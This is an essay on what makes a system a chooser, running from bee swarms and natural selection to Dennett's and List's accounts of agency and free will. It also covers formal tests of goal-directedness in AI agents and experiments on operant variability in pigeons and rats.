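Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* get a similar result by a different method. A scout recruits a nestmate by leading her to the site she has found. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* reports that the poorer the site, the longer the scout waits before recruiting. Once enough ants are recruiting this way, they start carrying nestmates to the site, which is faster, and the favoured site soon dominates.

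#### How a swarm avoids a tie

Recruitment alone doesn't guarantee that one option wins. Bonabeau and colleagues note that honeybees with two identical nectar sources at the same distance use both about equally. This doesn't harm a colony, but a swarm has only one queen and can't split between two homes. Bees committed to one site therefore give dancers for other sites a brief stop signal, and a dancer that receives several becomes uncommitted again. In 2012 Seeley and his colleagues reported an experiment with two identical boxes in which scouts gave these signals mainly to bees dancing for the other box.

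*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* describes the process with an equation for the share of bees committed to each site:

dxᵢ/dt = γᵢxᵤ − αᵢxᵢ + ρᵢxᵤxᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼᵢxⱼxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the share of bees committed to site i, and xᵤ is the uncommitted share. Bees discover the site at rate γ, abandon it at rate α and recruit others to it at rate ρ. β measures the effect of stop signals from bees committed to other sites. A site wins when its supporters reach a threshold, or quorum.

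Stop signals break a tie between two equally good sites by leaving more uncommitted bees for the larger side to recruit. If the sites have equal support and one then gains a tiny lead, the signals remove equal numbers of bees from each side, so the lead changes at the rate ρxᵤ − α. The following example uses invented values of 0.1 for γ, 0.2 for α and 1 for ρ. Without stop signals, each site levels off at 42 per cent of the bees and 16 per cent are uncommitted. The rate is 0.16 − 0.2, or −0.04, so the lead shrinks and the tie persists. With stop signals (β = 1), each site levels off at 31 per cent and 38 per cent are uncommitted, so the rate is 0.18 and the lead grows.

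### Natural selection and Skinner

Natural selection has shaped how swarms respond to quality. Bonabeau and colleagues point out that self-organised behaviour need not be useful. Selection can act on features that affect this behaviour, such as how quickly a pheromone evaporates, and has kept versions that helped colonies survive and reproduce.

For selection to happen without a chooser, individuals must differ in ways that they pass on to their offspring and that affect how many offspring they have. Suppose one variant leaves 5 per cent more offspring than another. The ratio of the first to the second then grows by a factor of 1.05 in each generation. If the first variant starts at 1 per cent of a large population, it will reach 50 per cent after about 94 generations and 99 per cent after about 188.

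Chance also affects which variants spread. In a population with N copies of a gene, a new variant that makes no difference to reproduction has a 1 in N probability of eventually replacing all the others. Biologists call this random change genetic drift. It differs from the ants' path because becoming more common doesn't make the variant more likely to increase again. Its numbers rise and fall at random until it disappears or takes over. Even a variant with a 5 per cent advantage has only about a 10 per cent probability of taking over if it begins as a single copy, because its first few carriers may happen to leave no offspring.

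In "Selection by Consequences" (*Science*, 1981), the psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that selection explains human behaviour as well as evolution. Natural selection shapes a species, reinforcement shapes an individual's behaviour during its lifetime, and a culture keeps practices that help the group solve its problems. When a pigeon happens to peck a disc and gets food, it pecks the disc more often. Skinner explained this by the food that followed earlier pecks, rather than by the pigeon's aim of getting more. He thought that people's apparent purposes had the same explanation, and that it was a mistake to treat a person as the one who starts her own behaviour.

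If Skinner is right, Alice tells the truth because honesty has benefited her, much as a species has thick fur because thick fur benefited its ancestors. But past rewards can't be the whole explanation even for rats. In an experiment that Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930, one group of rats explored a maze for ten days without finding food at the end. When the experimenters introduced food on the eleventh day, these rats quickly did as well as rats that had found food there from the start. They had learned the layout before there was any reward for using it. Alice can similarly consider how her friend would react to something she has never said before. Reinforcement may have shaped the abilities she uses to do this, but it can't have selected an answer she has never given.

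### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that even evolutionary biologists had helped themselves to a chooser. He made the case in "Against Darwinism" (2008) and, with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Biologists say that polar bears have white fur because of natural selection, but they also want to say what it was about the fur that selection favoured. In the Arctic, white bears are also bears that match their surroundings. The same bears survive whichever description we use, so Fodor asked what could make it true that evolution selected them for one trait and not the other. His argument runs roughly as follows:

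1. Two traits can always occur together in the animals that survive.
2. If selection was for one of them, there must be a fact about what would have happened had the traits come apart.
3. Only a mind that had one trait in view, or a law about which traits succeed, could supply that fact.
4. Natural selection has no mind, and there are no such laws, because a trait that helps in one setting may do harm in another.
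5. So there is no fact about which trait selection was for.

Fodor's argument does not apply to a breeder of white dogs, because she can be thinking of whiteness. He complained that biologists talk as if nature were a breeder while denying that it has any thoughts.

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, had already described a case that counts against the third step. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), he considered a toy containing balls of different sizes, with a series of levels whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. Only the smallest balls, which all happen to be green, reach the lowest level. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, because their size lets them through. If we painted them red, they would still fall to the bottom, whereas a large green ball would get stuck. It makes no difference that somebody made the toy, since a natural crack in a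 rock could sort pebbles in the same way.

Sober used this distinction against Fodor in 2008 and again in 2010, when Ned Block and Philip Kitcher also argued that causes can separate traits that always occur together. A white bear would stand out on bare dark ground, while a dark one would not. This suggests that fur helps a hunting bear by matching its surroundings, and that whiteness helps only because it matches the snow. Nobody has to think about either trait for this to be true.

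Fodor would still ask for the law behind the claim about dark ground, so the disagreement is partly about causation. He thought a trait's effect on survival must fall under a general law about that trait. His critics think local facts are enough, such as how light reflects from fur and what seals can see. They seem to be right, since a stone can break a window even if there is no law about what breaks windows. Sober adds that evolutionary theory does have general conditional principles, such as R. A. Fisher's explanation of why many species produce about as many males as females.

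This reply has a limit, because causes can distinguish two traits only if one could occur without the other and this would make a difference to the effects. People can draw finer distinctions in thought. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and would have been horrified to marry his mother, although they were the same woman. No sorting process could accept Jocasta and reject his mother. So Fodor was right that having something in mind is special, but wrong that all selection for a trait requires it.

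### What does a swarm lack?

The fact that no bee in a swarm compares the sites doesn't show that the swarm isn't a chooser, since no neuron in Alice's brain compares honesty with kindness either. Having a purpose may not require deliberation. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, quotes Aristotle's remark that it is absurd to deny purpose merely because we don't see the agent deliberating. Ball's example is a film of a white blood cell crawling after a bacterium, which most viewers find hard not to see as a hunt.

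The philosopher Samir Okasha offers a stricter standard in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). He thinks biologists are justified in treating an organism as an agent when its evolved traits work together towards one overall goal, normally survival and reproduction. He calls this "unity of purpose". It can fail, for example, when a gene is passed to more than half of an animal's sperm but reduces the animal's fertility. Groups can also meet the standard if conflict within them is rare. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which would develop into males, but other workers eat most of these eggs, and only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son. A honeybee colony therefore comes close to meeting Okasha's standard, whereas a flock of unrelated birds usually doesn't.

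Okasha is more doubtful about treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses the fittest variant. Selection has a direction at each step, but no overall goal explains where it leads, and it doesn't reliably make a population fitter. If cheats always leave more offspring than the cooperators around them, they can spread until everyone is worse off than when everyone cooperated. An agent that wanted a fit population would not choose this outcome.

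Unity of purpose isn't enough to make a swarm a chooser, if choosing means taking an option for a reason that favours it. The swarm responds to how good a cavity is, but evolution set its standard of goodness by shaping how scouts react to features such as volume. A person who usually wants a large flat can decide that size matters less this year because she will be travelling. There is no sign that a swarm can reconsider its standard like this, although later experiments could reveal more flexibility. Tests of whether a system is pursuing a goal may show that a swarm is aiming at a good home without showing that it can reconsider what makes a home good.

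### Accident, value and reasons

The word "selection" covers three kinds of explanation. In an *amplified accident*, the options may be equally good, and one wins because it got ahead early. If we repeated an equal-branch experiment, the other branch would win about half the time. In *selection sensitive to value*, an option wins because of a feature that makes it better by some standard. If Seeley and Buhrman had put the excellent cavity in a different position, we would expect most swarms to have still selected it. In *selection for reasons*, which alone is choosing in the full sense, the system takes some feature to count in favour of an option and selects the option on that basis.

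Sensitivity to value comes in degrees and can coexist with accident. The Argentine ants reliably found the short branch when both branches were available from the start, but mostly missed it when it was added later. A good mutation can disappear by chance, and one of Seeley and Buhrman's five trials ended with an inferior box. These categories therefore apply to particular outcomes rather than whole systems, and classifying an outcome requires asking what would have happened if the options or the early events had been different.

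The step from value to reasons is harder to observe, because both make the better option more likely to win. One difference is that a reason can depend on a mistake. A diner may order three-day-old sushi because she thinks it is fresh. Her belief explains her choice, even though the sushi has no freshness that could have caused it. Scouts can be wrong about a cavity too, so a single error doesn't show that a swarm has reasons. But the diner can also find out that she was wrong, see that she no longer has that reason to order the sushi, and ask for the curry.

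## The view that a system chooses if it is best explained as choosing

The diner who gives up the old sushi and asks for the curry is easy to understand if we suppose that she has beliefs and desires. Some philosophers think that this is most of what makes her a chooser. On their view, we should ask whether the best explanation of her behaviour treats her as choosing, and we don't need to find a special event in her brain or a gap in the laws of nature.

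The view builds on Dennett's distinction between three ways of predicting what something will do, which he called stances. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about how the thing is made. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was built to do, which is how most people predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. In a passage that List quotes, Dennett counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" as an intentional system by definition.

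The intentional stance works much better for some things than for others. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses several of Dennett's examples. If we suppose that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are easier to use. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that proposes moves is at the other extreme. A mechanical description of it is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas it takes very few words to suppose that it wants to win.

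List gives a human example in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*. He asks one taxi driver to take him to Victoria Station and, the next day, another to take him to King's Cross. Each driver takes him where he asked to go. In physical terms, the trips are two very different series of events in two brains and two cars, and it would be hard to say what they had in common. On an intentional account, each driver understood where he wanted to go and had a reason to take him there.

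### List's three conditions

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List extends Dennett's method from agency to free will, which he defines by three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** the system acts in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

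Something causally controls an action only if the action would not have happened without it and would also have happened with it in similar circumstances. Suppose a committee member raises her arm to vote yes. Her intention to vote yes meets both conditions. The exact state of her neurons fails the first, because if a few of them had fired slightly differently, she would still have had the intention and raised her arm. List concludes that the intention explains the action better than the exact brain state does, even though that brain state physically realises the intention.

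List has weakened the test for whether a system meets these conditions. In the first version of the paper, in 2024, List asked whether viewing the system this way was "explanatorily indispensable". In the latest version, from August 2025, List asks only whether we have "good explanatory reasons" to do so. We can have such reasons even if we could explain the system's behaviour without viewing it this way.

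### Options in a deterministic system

Many compatibilists drop the requirement for alternatives. Dennett did so in some of his writings, citing Martin Luther, who reportedly said "I can do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church. Luther's stand seems free, even if he couldn't have done otherwise. List keeps the requirement and thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which Luther wasn't prepared to do.

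List argues that intentional explanations presuppose alternatives. When political scientists explain why somebody voted for a party, they assume that she had several parties to choose from, considered them in the light of her preferences, and chose one on that basis. If we removed the other parties from the explanation, her preferences would have no role in it. An engineer who asks why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction is also asking why it did one thing rather than another.

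List uses his branching histories to argue that even a deterministic program can leave room for choice. The code and the contents of memory fix what the program does next, so only one next step is possible given every bit in the computer. But several may be possible given only what the system represents and what it is trying to achieve, and he thinks this second description is the relevant one for asking what an agent can do.

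In 2020, the philosopher Gideon Rosen raised the possibility that the other options exist only in the agent's imagination. On this reading, a voter believes she could vote for either of two parties, but only one vote is possible. List replies that decision theorists don't use the word "option" this way. They have a separate term, "consideration set", for the options that a person takes seriously, which would be unnecessary if all options were imaginary. This is good evidence of what the theorists mean but weaker evidence that the options are real, because a theory can be useful even if some of its assumptions are only convenient.

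List also distinguishes having options from behaving randomly or unpredictably. In his example, he doesn't like alcohol, so he always orders a soft drink at restaurants. His friends can predict this, but only because they know his reasons. Wine is on the menu and he could order it, but he chooses not to. If choosing required unpredictability, people would choose less as their friends came to understand them better.

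If List's preferences lead him to a soft drink every time, then a person in his state of mind never orders wine. Wine is still an option because he would get it if he ordered it, and because we have to mention what he turned down to explain his order. In this example, then, whether he has a choice depends mostly on which options are available to him, and very little on branching histories.

This view helps with the luck objection when an agent's reasons clearly favour one side. MacBride's *Choice Paralysis* (2023) discusses earlier work in which List and Wlodek Rabinowicz distinguish being able to act otherwise from being able to act otherwise while endorsing it. Free will requires only the first ability. If Alice had much better reasons to be honest, List can say that she was able to lie but would not have, given what she believed and wanted, so her honesty was not luck.

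According to MacBride, List doesn't think an agent chooses freely if it can't resolve a conflict between its reasons. Pablo, torn between the bar and his home, may be in this position. Kane and Balaguer think freedom is most likely to be found in torn decisions, so List's view is almost the reverse of theirs. List doesn't have to explain how Pablo settles a tie, but he does have to say that Pablo has less freedom, or none, in decisions that may matter to Pablo a great deal.

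### Chess programs

List thinks we should attribute free will only when an explanation in terms of choice is better than the alternatives, and that for a simple chess program it isn't. The program seems to fit his account too easily, because it scores the result of every legal move and plays the move with the highest score. But List points out that we can also describe it as a rule that takes each position to the next, without mentioning choices or goals.

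List's answer is open to question. Chess has more than 10<sup>40</sup> legal positions, so nobody could write out the rule as a table. In practice, we would say that the program plays whichever move scores highest. List acknowledges in a note that if the rule has to mention the program's objective, we may not have eliminated choice from the explanation. He could still distinguish the program from a person by its narrower range of representations and goals, but choosing would then be a matter of degree.

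He also suggests that the verdict would change for an AI system so complex that explaining its behaviour without referring to intentions was practically infeasible. What is feasible depends partly on who is explaining. If engineers found a short mechanical explanation of a complex system, the system could lose its free will on this test although nothing about it had changed.

### Voyager and the imaginary drones

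Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, applied List's conditions to AI agents in a 2025 article in *AI and Ethics*. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes his two cases. One is Voyager, which uses a large language model to play the video game Minecraft. It sets itself tasks, writes code to carry them out and saves the programs that work. The other is the "Spitenik", an imaginary killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. Martela concludes that both seem to meet all three conditions. He thinks we need to assume that the latest AI agents have free will to understand and predict them, and he calls what they have functional free will.

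Martela, quoted in ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, says that a human, an animal or a machine has free will if an outside observer can understand its behaviour only by assuming that it makes free choices. Whether we must assume this of Voyager depends on what we want to explain. Suppose that it already has a stone pickaxe and goes looking for iron. We can explain why it keeps finding new things to do by pointing to the part of the program that repeatedly prompts the language model for another task. But this doesn't explain why it looked for iron rather than wood. For that, it is more helpful to say that it was trying to make a better pickaxe and had represented iron as what it needed.

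The Spitenik can't provide the same kind of evidence, because its description determines how it behaves. It can show what List's conditions would imply about a drone with certain abilities, but we would have to study actual drones to find out whether any have those abilities.

### Free will and responsibility

Aalto University also reports Martela's view that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. He thinks free will brings AI a step closer to that responsibility, which may move from developers to the AI agents.

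*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that List has confused free will with functional autonomy, which is the ability to pursue goals flexibly without human intervention. If every sufficiently complex system is free, a company could blame its product by saying the system decided. To prevent this, *The Pragmatist Approach* distinguishes three levels. Functional autonomy is the lowest, and the only one present AI systems reach. Strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. Moral responsibility requires sensitivity to norms as well.

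Some of this criticism does not apply to List. He says explicitly that free will is not enough for responsibility, which also requires moral cognition, and that animals may have free will without moral cognition. The charge that he rejects emergence and treats high-level descriptions as mere summaries is also mistaken. He argues that agency is a real, emergent phenomenon and that intentions cause actions. A company would not escape responsibility merely because its product had chosen something, since an employer can be responsible for what its employees choose to do.

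The point about revising goals is more persuasive. A system may pursue a goal very flexibly without being able to reconsider it, as a swarm apparently does, and List's conditions don't distinguish such a system from a person who can. However, *The Pragmatist Approach* also claims that revising goals requires conscious experience and emotions such as guilt and pride, and some of its evidence concerns when ordinary people will say that a robot has free will. That is evidence about people's concept of free will, not about whether a system without feelings could revise its goals. MacBride also thinks that List's account needs consciousness, but for a different reason, which is that without it nothing would settle what an agent's beliefs and desires are about.

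### In the eye of the beholder?

If being a chooser just means being usefully explained as one, then whether Alice chooses seems to depend on what other people find useful. In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett discussed a version of this worry that he credited to Robert Nozick. In it, Martians understand physics so well that they can predict every human movement from the positions of particles. They would never need the intentional stance, so it might seem that for them nobody has beliefs.

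Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he places an order for 500 shares. He could have placed the same order with different finger movements, in different words or by telephone, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Martians who didn't see this would miss a pattern that exists whether or not anyone uses it.

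List suggests instead that the success of an intentional explanation can be evidence that a system is an agent, but isn't what makes it one. In the same way, a driving licence is evidence that somebody can drive, but being able to drive doesn't consist in having a licence. This makes agency more than a matter of interpretation, but it also means that an intentional explanation might succeed when the system isn't an agent. A realist like List therefore needs to say what further fact the explanation is evidence for. Several AI researchers have proposed formal tests that might supply an answer.

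### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They considered a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under one set of hypotheses, the triangle is a device whose next move depends only on its last move and what is in front of it. There are 24 such situations, since it has four possible last moves and might face six kinds of cell. Under another set, the triangle is an agent heading for one of the balloons. Both sets allow for mistakes, so an agent can sometimes step in the wrong direction.

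They gave the device and agent hypotheses equal probability at the start. If the observed moves have probability *G* on the agent hypotheses and *D* on the device hypotheses, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | moves) = G / (G + D)

Because *G* and *D* are tiny, their negative natural logarithms are easier to compare. A lower number means a better explanation, and a difference of *d* means odds of e<sup>d</sup> to 1.

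| Movement | Device | Agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | over 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

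The test doesn't require an agent to be efficient. The triangle took almost twice as long as necessary to reach the blue balloon, but the balloon was hard to reach, and the device hypotheses explained how the triangle got there even less well than the agent hypotheses did. Neither kind of hypothesis explained the random moves well, but the device hypotheses were only slightly better, and this was enough to give them a probability of 92 per cent.

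The results depend on which explanations the observer considers. In another case, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon, then change its mind and go to another. The device explanation scored 64.5, where lower is better. An agent explanation with one fixed goal scored 92.1, but one that let the agent switch goals scored 30.3. An observer would therefore strongly favour the device explanation if they considered only agents with fixed goals, and the agent explanation if they also considered agents that change their minds.

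Similarly, a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device. But the agent hypotheses included only the four balloons as goals, so adding the goal of avoiding walls would have made the comparison fairer. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer in this way. They call their probability subjective and say it reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

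### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) find two faults in this approach. When a system has only one simple decision to make, such as left or right, its behaviour is already so easy to describe that mentioning a goal can't shorten the description. The approach also considers only what the system actually does, not what it would do in other circumstances. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe may look very good at stopping the water, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

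They propose instead that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. This captures part of what it means to act for a reason, since the company sets its price because of what it expects the price to achieve.

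Their simplest example is a mouse that can go left or right over ice to look for cheese. It ends up where it meant to go 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, its probability of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it tries to go left, the probability of getting the cheese is 0.30. If an experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse should start trying to go left. It should do the same if the experimenter instead leaves the cheese where it was but makes the ice carry the mouse the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. A mouse that learns about each change over repeated trials and adjusts to both is doing more than repeating a movement that used to work.

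Changing the ice reveals more than moving the cheese, because an animal that automatically turned towards the smell of cheese would follow it to the other side just as an animal that wanted it would. On the altered ice, the automatic animal would keep turning towards the smell and mostly end up on the wrong side. An animal that responded to the results of its movements would learn to turn away from the smell.

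List's realist could say that this kind of adaptation is the fact that makes an intentional explanation a good one. The observer, who could be one of the Martians, still has to decide what to change in the experiment, but whether the system adapts doesn't depend on how the observer prefers to explain it.

### Two systems that go left

An invented example shows why an observer has to change something. Two systems, Lefty and Tracker, each go left 70 per cent of the time while there is food on the left. When the observer moves the food to the right, Lefty still goes left 70 per cent of the time, but Tracker goes left only 30 per cent.

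| | Goes left when food is on the left | Goes left when food is on the right | Information about the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lefty | 70% | 70% | 0 bits |
| Tracker | 70% | 30% | 0.12 bits |

The last column gives the mutual information between the food's location and the system's movement. This is how much an observer who sees only the movement learns, on average, about where the food is. It equals the uncertainty about the movement before we know where the food is, minus the uncertainty that remains once we do:

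I = H(movement) − H(movement | food)

If an event has probability *p*, the uncertainty about whether it happens is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. Suppose the food is equally likely to be on either side. Tracker then goes left half the time overall, so the uncertainty about its movement is 1 bit. Once we know where the food is, we can predict its movement with 70 per cent accuracy, which reduces the uncertainty by 0.12 bits, to 0.88 bits. Lefty goes left 70 per cent of the time wherever the food is, so the uncertainty about its movement is 0.88 bits whether or not we know the food's location, and the reduction is zero.

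As long as the food stays on the left, we cannot tell Tracker from Lefty, however many trials we observe. Once the food is on the right, the evidence builds up quickly. If a system goes right in seven of ten trials, as we would expect of Tracker, the odds favour Tracker over Lefty by (0.7/0.3)<sup>4</sup>, or about 30 to 1.

In each situation, Tracker's movement is exactly as uncertain as Lefty's. We can suppose that both are matters of chance, so that a replay could go either way. But only Tracker's movement depends on where the food is, so Tracker has a small amount of control that Lefty lacks. A deterministic system that always went to the food would have more control, with a full bit of information. This result fits both List's claim that control doesn't require indeterminism and the claim that some indeterminism needn't remove control.

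Information alone doesn't show that a system has a goal. A weathervane carries a good deal of information about the wind, and a system that moved away from the food 70 per cent of the time would carry as much information about the food as Tracker does.

### How goal-directed is it?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure on Dennett's idea that we should attribute goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. We start with a possible goal, such as getting the food. For each level of success a system could have, we work out the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that we assume nothing about the system except how well it pursues the goal. We then use these behaviours as models of the system, and calculate how much better the best one predicts its actual behaviour than random guessing does.

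For a single choice between two equally likely locations, the result is simple. If the system gets the food in a proportion *p* of trials, its goal-directedness is

ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Scores are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 nats, one that always goes to it scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Tracker scores 0.08 nats, or 0.12 bits. This matches the mutual information because Tracker finds food equally well on both sides. Lefty gets the food half the time overall, so it scores 0.

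MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. The weathervane therefore isn't directed towards changing the wind, however closely it follows the wind's direction. But the measure doesn't distinguish seeking a goal from avoiding it. A mouse that never goes to the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving avoidance a negative score if we want to separate the two.

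The score also depends on the goal we test. Lefty scores zero for getting food, but it ends up on the left in 70 per cent of trials, so it scores 0.12 bits for being on the left, the same as Tracker scores for food. MacDermott and colleagues extend their measure to cases in which we don't know the goal by searching through a set of candidates, but a large enough set is likely to include a goal that fits.

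Kenton and colleagues' test can help distinguish a goal from a habit. Suppose an experimenter puts both systems on ice that usually carries them the opposite way from the way they set off. If Lefty learns to set off to the right so that it still ends up on the left, being on the left is plausibly its goal. If it keeps setting off to the left and sliding to the right, it has only a habit of setting off to the left.

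### Depending on the frame

In "Agency Is Frame-Dependent" (2025), David Abel and colleagues argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference. They consider four features that philosophers have thought essential to agency: a boundary between the system and its surroundings, being the source of one's actions, having goals, and adapting. They argue that to tell whether a system has any of these, we first have to make choices that the system itself doesn't determine, such as where to draw its boundary and which goals to count.

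Kenton and colleagues use a thermostat to illustrate how whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where we draw its boundary. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, and the room will get colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by their definition it isn't an agent. But designers who had known about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. If we draw the boundary around the thermostat and the process that created it, the combined system does adapt and is an agent.

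The number of agents in a system can depend on how much detail we include when describing it. Some learning programs have a critic, which estimates how much reward each possible action will bring, and an actor, which takes the action the critic rates most highly. In a detailed description of such a program, Kenton and colleagues find two agents with different objectives. The critic's objective is to make accurate estimates, and the actor's is to follow them. In a coarser description of the same program, they find one agent, which pursues reward. They regard both descriptions as accurate.

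Once we have fixed what counts as the thermostat, we can find out whether it adapts. The answer depends on where we draw the boundary, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Similarly, it is a fact that a passenger on a train is moving relative to the track and at rest relative to her seat. The two boundaries also lead to different predictions. If we replace the heater tonight, we shouldn't expect the thermostat to behave sensibly tomorrow, though the manufacturer may eventually sell one that does.

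Whether a system counts as an agent depends on the period considered as well as on where its boundary is drawn. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by trial and error generally isn't an agent once training ends, because it can no longer adapt, whereas the training process is one. Voyager is a harder case because its language model stays the same throughout the game, but when one of its programs fails, Voyager can use the error message to write another. If a modified version of Minecraft required copper instead of iron for a pickaxe, the model would not change, but Voyager as a whole might learn to look for copper.

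## Can animals and people control their own randomness?

Tracker, the imaginary system that goes to the food 70 per cent of the time, adjusts its direction to the food but is just as random wherever the food is. Real animals may also be able to adjust how random they are. Suppose a hare runs straight for cover when it is alone but zigzags when a dog is close behind. The hare is then less predictable when unpredictability is useful, even if nothing explains why it turned left at a particular moment.

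Whether animals and people can control their own randomness matters to the luck objection. If they can raise or lower the variability of their behaviour to achieve something, chance can serve their goals, as Noble and Noble suppose. Otherwise, the variability just happens to them, like a hand tremor.

### Pigeons that earned food by varying

In 1985, Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer published a series of experiments in which pigeons earned food by being unpredictable (described in Neuringer and Jensen, 2010, *Operant Variability and Voluntary Action*). In each trial, a pigeon pecked eight times on two keys, left and right, so it could produce 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, different sequences. It got food if its sequence differed from those of the previous five trials, and a short timeout if it didn't. The birds' sequences became highly variable and earned food on most trials.

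Irregular rewards can make animals vary their behaviour even when varying it gains them nothing. To rule this out, Page and Neuringer used a yoked control, in which each bird got food on the same trials as in an earlier session, regardless of what it pecked. The birds then varied much less and tended to peck one key repeatedly.

The birds also varied their sequences more when the task required it. Page and Neuringer required each sequence to differ from those in a set number of previous trials, which they raised from 1 to as many as 50. At the higher values, the birds' sequences were almost as variable as those of a random process. In another experiment, the birds learned to peck LRRLL when the keys were blue and to vary their sequences when the keys were red. When the experimenters swapped the colours, the birds learned to do the opposite.

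People can be variable in one respect and repetitive in another. In a 2002 experiment, college students earned points by drawing rectangles on a screen, but nobody told them the scoring rules. One group had to keep the area roughly constant while varying the shape and position. Other groups had to keep the shape or the position constant instead. All of them learned to do what their group's rule required.

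#### Memory or a random process?

A pigeon doesn't need randomness to avoid its recent sequences if it can remember them. Page and Neuringer tested this by lengthening the sequences from four pecks to six and then eight, while requiring each to differ from the previous three. A bird that relied on memory would have had to remember 24 pecks instead of 12, so it should have done worse. A bird that pecked at random should have done better, because long sequences rarely match by accident. If each peck is like the toss of a fair coin, the probability that a sequence of *n* pecks differs from all of the previous three is

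P = (1 − 1/2ⁿ)³

This is 0.82 for four pecks, 0.95 for six and 0.99 for eight. The pigeons did earn food more often as the sequences got longer.

Neuringer later made rats wait up to 20 seconds between lever presses. Longer waits made it harder for rats to repeat LLRR, presumably because each press had served as a cue for the next, but helped rats that had to vary their presses earn food more often. Alcohol also made rats bad at repeating LLRR, but they varied as well as ever. Both were tested within a single session, with one set of lights and tones signalling that the rats had to repeat LLRR and another signalling that they had to vary.

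These results are good evidence that the animals weren't working through a list of what they had already done, but they don't show that the animals used chance. As Neuringer and Jensen acknowledge, the sequences might be only pseudo-random, and they might fail another test of randomness however many they pass.

People usually fail statistical tests of randomness when they are simply asked to respond randomly. Neuringer gave students statistical feedback after every 100 responses, and after tens of thousands of responses their sequences passed ten tests at once. He trained himself to pass as many as 30. People therefore seem able to learn to produce something close to randomness.

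### What does the reward strengthen?

Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, agree that animals reliably vary their behaviour more when their food depends on it. They doubt that the reward strengthens variability itself, the way it can strengthen pressing a lever hard or fast.

In their alternative account, rewards act on many particular responses. A sequence that has just earned food will not earn it again for a while, so repeating it goes unrewarded and the bird's tendency to produce it weakens. Sequences that the bird has neglected can earn food again, which strengthens its tendency to produce them. The bird's behaviour therefore varies a lot, although nothing in the bird represents variety or aims at it. Similarly, people fishing on a lake will spread out if crowded spots yield fewer fish, even if none of them cares how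 spread out they are.

The yoked control does not rule this out. In that condition, a bird can peck the same sequence every time and still get food at irregular intervals, so no sequence goes consistently unrewarded. The two conditions therefore differ in how they reward particular sequences as well as in whether they reward variety.

Nergaard and Holth also point out that variability doesn't respond to rewards in the usual way. Animals normally learn a response faster when the reward follows it closely, but when the task is to vary, they do better with forced pauses between responses. In one experiment, pigeons had to produce four-peck sequences that differed from their last two. They succeeded in fewer than 32 per cent of trials when they could peck freely, but in about 75 per cent when they had to wait two seconds after each peck. Animals that have to repeat a response also tend to become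 more accurate as the reward approaches, whereas animals that have to vary their responses become more repetitive.

The effect of the key colours is harder to explain by the weakening of recent sequences alone, because a bird that has just been repeating LRRLL under blue light has to start varying under red. Nergaard and Holth could say that many sequences have become about equally strong under red light. On either account, how much the bird varies depends on the light and on what has earned food under it. The accounts differ over whether the bird can switch to varying as such, or whether its variability is a by-product of many smaller adjustments, as an ant colony's strong preference for one branch can arise from ants that have no such preference.

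### Rats that stop trying to outguess an opponent

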